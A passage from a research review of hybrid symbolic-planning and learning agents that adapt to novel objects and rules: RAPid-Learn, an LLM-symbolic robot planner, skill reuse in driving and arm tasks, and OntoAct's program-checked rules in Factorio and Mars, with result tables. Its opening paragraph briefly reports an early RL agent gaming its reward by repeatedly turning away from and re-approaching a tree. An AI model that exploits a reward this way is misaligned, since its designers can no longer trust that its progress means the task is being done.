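The comparison includes no agent that learned the changed task from scratch. With a reward only for the finished pogo stick, reinforcement learning could not solve even the original task. The researchers therefore also rewarded the transfer agents for intermediate actions such as approaching a tree. One early agent exploited this by repeatedly turning away from a tree and approaching it again until the episode ended. In the final version, they rewarded only actions that were useful at that moment, and the two agents learned the original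 task in 247,000 and 1.48 million steps.

RAPid-Learn starts learning only when an operator fails, so it would miss a shortcut if the old plan still worked. It also needs a plan that looks valid, because it starts learning at the step that fails.

### A language model names the missing action

A new object can leave the planner with no plan to try. *Novelty Adaptation Through Hybrid Large Language Model (LLM)-Symbolic Planning* (Lu, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that has to put a coffee pod into a machine. The arm can pick up a pod from the table, but the pod is now in a closed drawer, and none of the planner's operators involve drawers.

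A learner that moved at random until it reached a state from which planning could resume would almost certainly never open the drawer and take out the pod. The system instead asks a language model, OpenAI's o3, for one missing operator that the robot could use in its current state. It asks five times and keeps the most common answer, "open the drawer". A symbolic search still finds no plan with this operator, because the robot also has no operator for taking things out of a drawer. The system therefore asks again, this time about the state that would follow opening the drawer. With "pick up from the drawer" added, the search finds a plan. Unlike RAPid-Learn's policies, both additions are ordinary PDDL operators, which the planner can also apply to other drawers.

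The robot still has to learn the movements. The language model lists the effects of each operator in order, so to open the drawer, the robot must first grasp it. A smaller language model writes three candidate reward functions, which measure, for example, how much closer the gripper has come to the handle. A PPO agent trains with each function, and the system drops the least successful candidate every 200,000 steps. Progress towards grasping earns at most 1 point per step, and a successful grasp earns 10. In the next phase, the limit for progress rises to 10 and opening the drawer earns 100, so the agent has a reason to continue after grasping it.

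Lu and colleagues tested finding the operators and learning the movements separately. For the first test, the alternative was a PPO agent that explored for up to a million steps. For the second, the alternatives were agents that received a reward only for completing all effects, or only for completing each effect in turn:

| Obstacle | Operators found, language model | Operators found, exploration | Skill success, written rewards | Skill success, best alternative |
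|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lid on a pot | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 99% | 58% |
| Nut on an unfamiliar peg | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 89% | 13% |
| Pod in an open box | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 100% | 14% |
| Pod in a closed drawer | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 99% for each of two skills | 10% to open, 0% to take out |

Exploration worked only for the lid, which a random movement can knock off the pot. The language model and the search took about 11 minutes to find the operators for the drawer, while exploration had not succeeded after more than seven hours. If the failures are independent, the robot would complete the drawer task in about 69% of attempts (0.7 × 0.99 × 0.99). The missing experience hinders the first stage much less than the second, because proposing an operator requires no movement, while learning one typically took hundreds of thousands of simulated steps.

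People supplied every predicate the new operators needed, such as whether a container is open, and the type of each new object. The system got the true facts from the simulator, so the robot did not have to recognise an open drawer from a camera image. All the new objects were common household or workshop items that behaved as their names suggest. The tests therefore do not show what would happen with a drawer that opens only when pushed, where the language model's general knowledge could be misleading.

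### Reusing skills or learning new ones

*Breaking Task Impasses Quickly* (Lorang, 2026) combines planning with several levels of learned skills. When every known way of carrying out an operator fails, the system decides whether the change is local or global. It learns a new combination of existing skills for a local change, such as an obstacle on the road, and trains a new controller from basic movements for a global one.

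A second component rewards the agent for exploring unfamiliar situations and turns its observations into PDDL operators, a step RAPid-Learn lacked. For instance, after learning to pick up an apple, the agent can consider an operator for picking up an orange and plan with it. A third component trains one policy for many symbolic goals and reuses failed attempts as examples of reaching some other goal.

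The tests used a simulated car and a simulated robot arm that puts a can in a bin. Each component faced five changes, and Lorang compared it each time with the best existing hybrid method. The components succeeded more often in 11 of the 15 comparisons, equally often in two and less often in two. They learned faster in nine and more slowly in four.

The car benefited most from reusing skills. With an obstacle on the road, it adapted in about 56,000 steps, compared with 700,000 for the best alternative. On ice, and with a damaged tyre in the rain, both methods took the maximum two million steps. A likely reason is that ice changes the effect of every steering and braking command, so the old skills are of little use. With ice and an obstacle together, the car adapted in 50,000 steps but succeeded only 60% of the time, compared with 20% for the alternative.

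Lorang describes these results as preliminary. Each component ran on its own, so it is unclear how much they would achieve together.

### Rules that a program can check

A language model can also propose rules about how a world works, and a separate program can check them before the agent relies on them. *OntoAct* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated factories from the game Factorio. Each factory has one hidden fault. The agent receives old maintenance records, inspects machines, and has a limited number of turns to replace or refill the right part. The researchers replaced the names of items and recipes with meaningless labels, so knowing the game helps little.

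OntoAct first turns the records into general rules. One record might link a stoppage at machine B to a failure at A, and another might link a stoppage at C to a failure at B. The language model proposes a rule about suppliers and the machines they feed, and the checking program accepts it only if it has the right form and cites valid records. When C stops in a new episode, the rule points to a possible cause upstream.

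The agent then forms a hypothesis about the fault and lists the readings it would expect if the hypothesis were true. One contradictory reading refutes the hypothesis, which is confirmed only if every listed reading agrees. If readings are missing, the hypothesis stays open and the agent can inspect more machines. The checker blocks repairs that need an explanation until the agent has a confirmed hypothesis. A failed repair can still refute a confirmed hypothesis.

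Lee and colleagues compared OntoAct with several other systems, all using the same language model, GPT-5.6 Luna. IfR writes its rules in ordinary language. WALL-E, a 2025 system, has a language model predict the result of each action and writes program rules from its mistakes. These rules can then veto an action. The table combines the results for small, medium and large factories:

| System | Trace a chain of dependencies (44 faults) | Combine a past repair, a plan and a reading (32) | Rule out known faults (28) | All 104 |
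|---|---|---|---|---|
| OntoAct | 70% | 100% | 89% | 85% |
| IfR | 30% | 91% | 93% | 65% |
| WALL-E | 9% | 31% | 61% | 30% |
| Language model without learned rules | 11% | 69% | 75% | 46% |

OntoAct's advantage is largest for chains, where no single record contains the answer. It also made about two unsuccessful repairs per episode, while WALL-E made 7 to 15, depending on factory size. With a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, OntoAct repaired all 36 faults in the medium factories.

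WALL-E did worse than the same language model without any learned rules, so explicit rules alone are not enough. But Lee and colleagues designed the factory test and adapted WALL-E to it themselves, which may have put WALL-E at a disadvantage. The gap was much smaller on 134 household tasks from ALFWorld, an established test, where OntoAct completed 99% and WALL-E 96%. OntoAct made about half as many calls to the language model, because it checks conditions with ordinary code where WALL-E uses the language model to make a prediction.

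The researchers also tested OntoAct on *Mars*, the collection of altered survival games in which DreamerV3 had done badly. OntoAct's average reward over seven altered worlds was 7.8, compared with 4.4 for WALL-E. Its lead was largest when only the task requirements had changed, at 11.3 to 3.9. When terrain, survival rules and task requirements had all changed, OntoAct scored 1.1 and WALL-E scored 0.7, and neither had learned enough to play well.

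The records from *Mars* show how the checker helps. Lee and colleagues looked at rules about required resources that both OntoAct and IfR had learned correctly. OntoAct's language model broke these rules in 70 of its 245 first proposals, and the checker stopped all 70 before the agent acted. IfR had the same rules in writing, but 20 of its 107 commands still broke them.

People defined the kinds of objects, relations and rules that OntoAct may use, and the rules of each world stayed fixed during play. OntoAct can revise its belief about which machine is broken, but these tests don't show whether it could replace a rule that had become false, as EvoBelief did when a different key began to open the door.

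A rule that is too strict causes a different kind of failure. NeSyC, another system in the comparison, learns logical conditions for each action and plans only with actions that satisfy them. It repaired none of the 104 faults. Lee and colleagues examined its worst games in *Mars* and found that the conditions it had learned were too restrictive for it to form a plan, so it repeatedly waited. Waiting prevented it from taking the actions that would have shown its conditions to be wrong.
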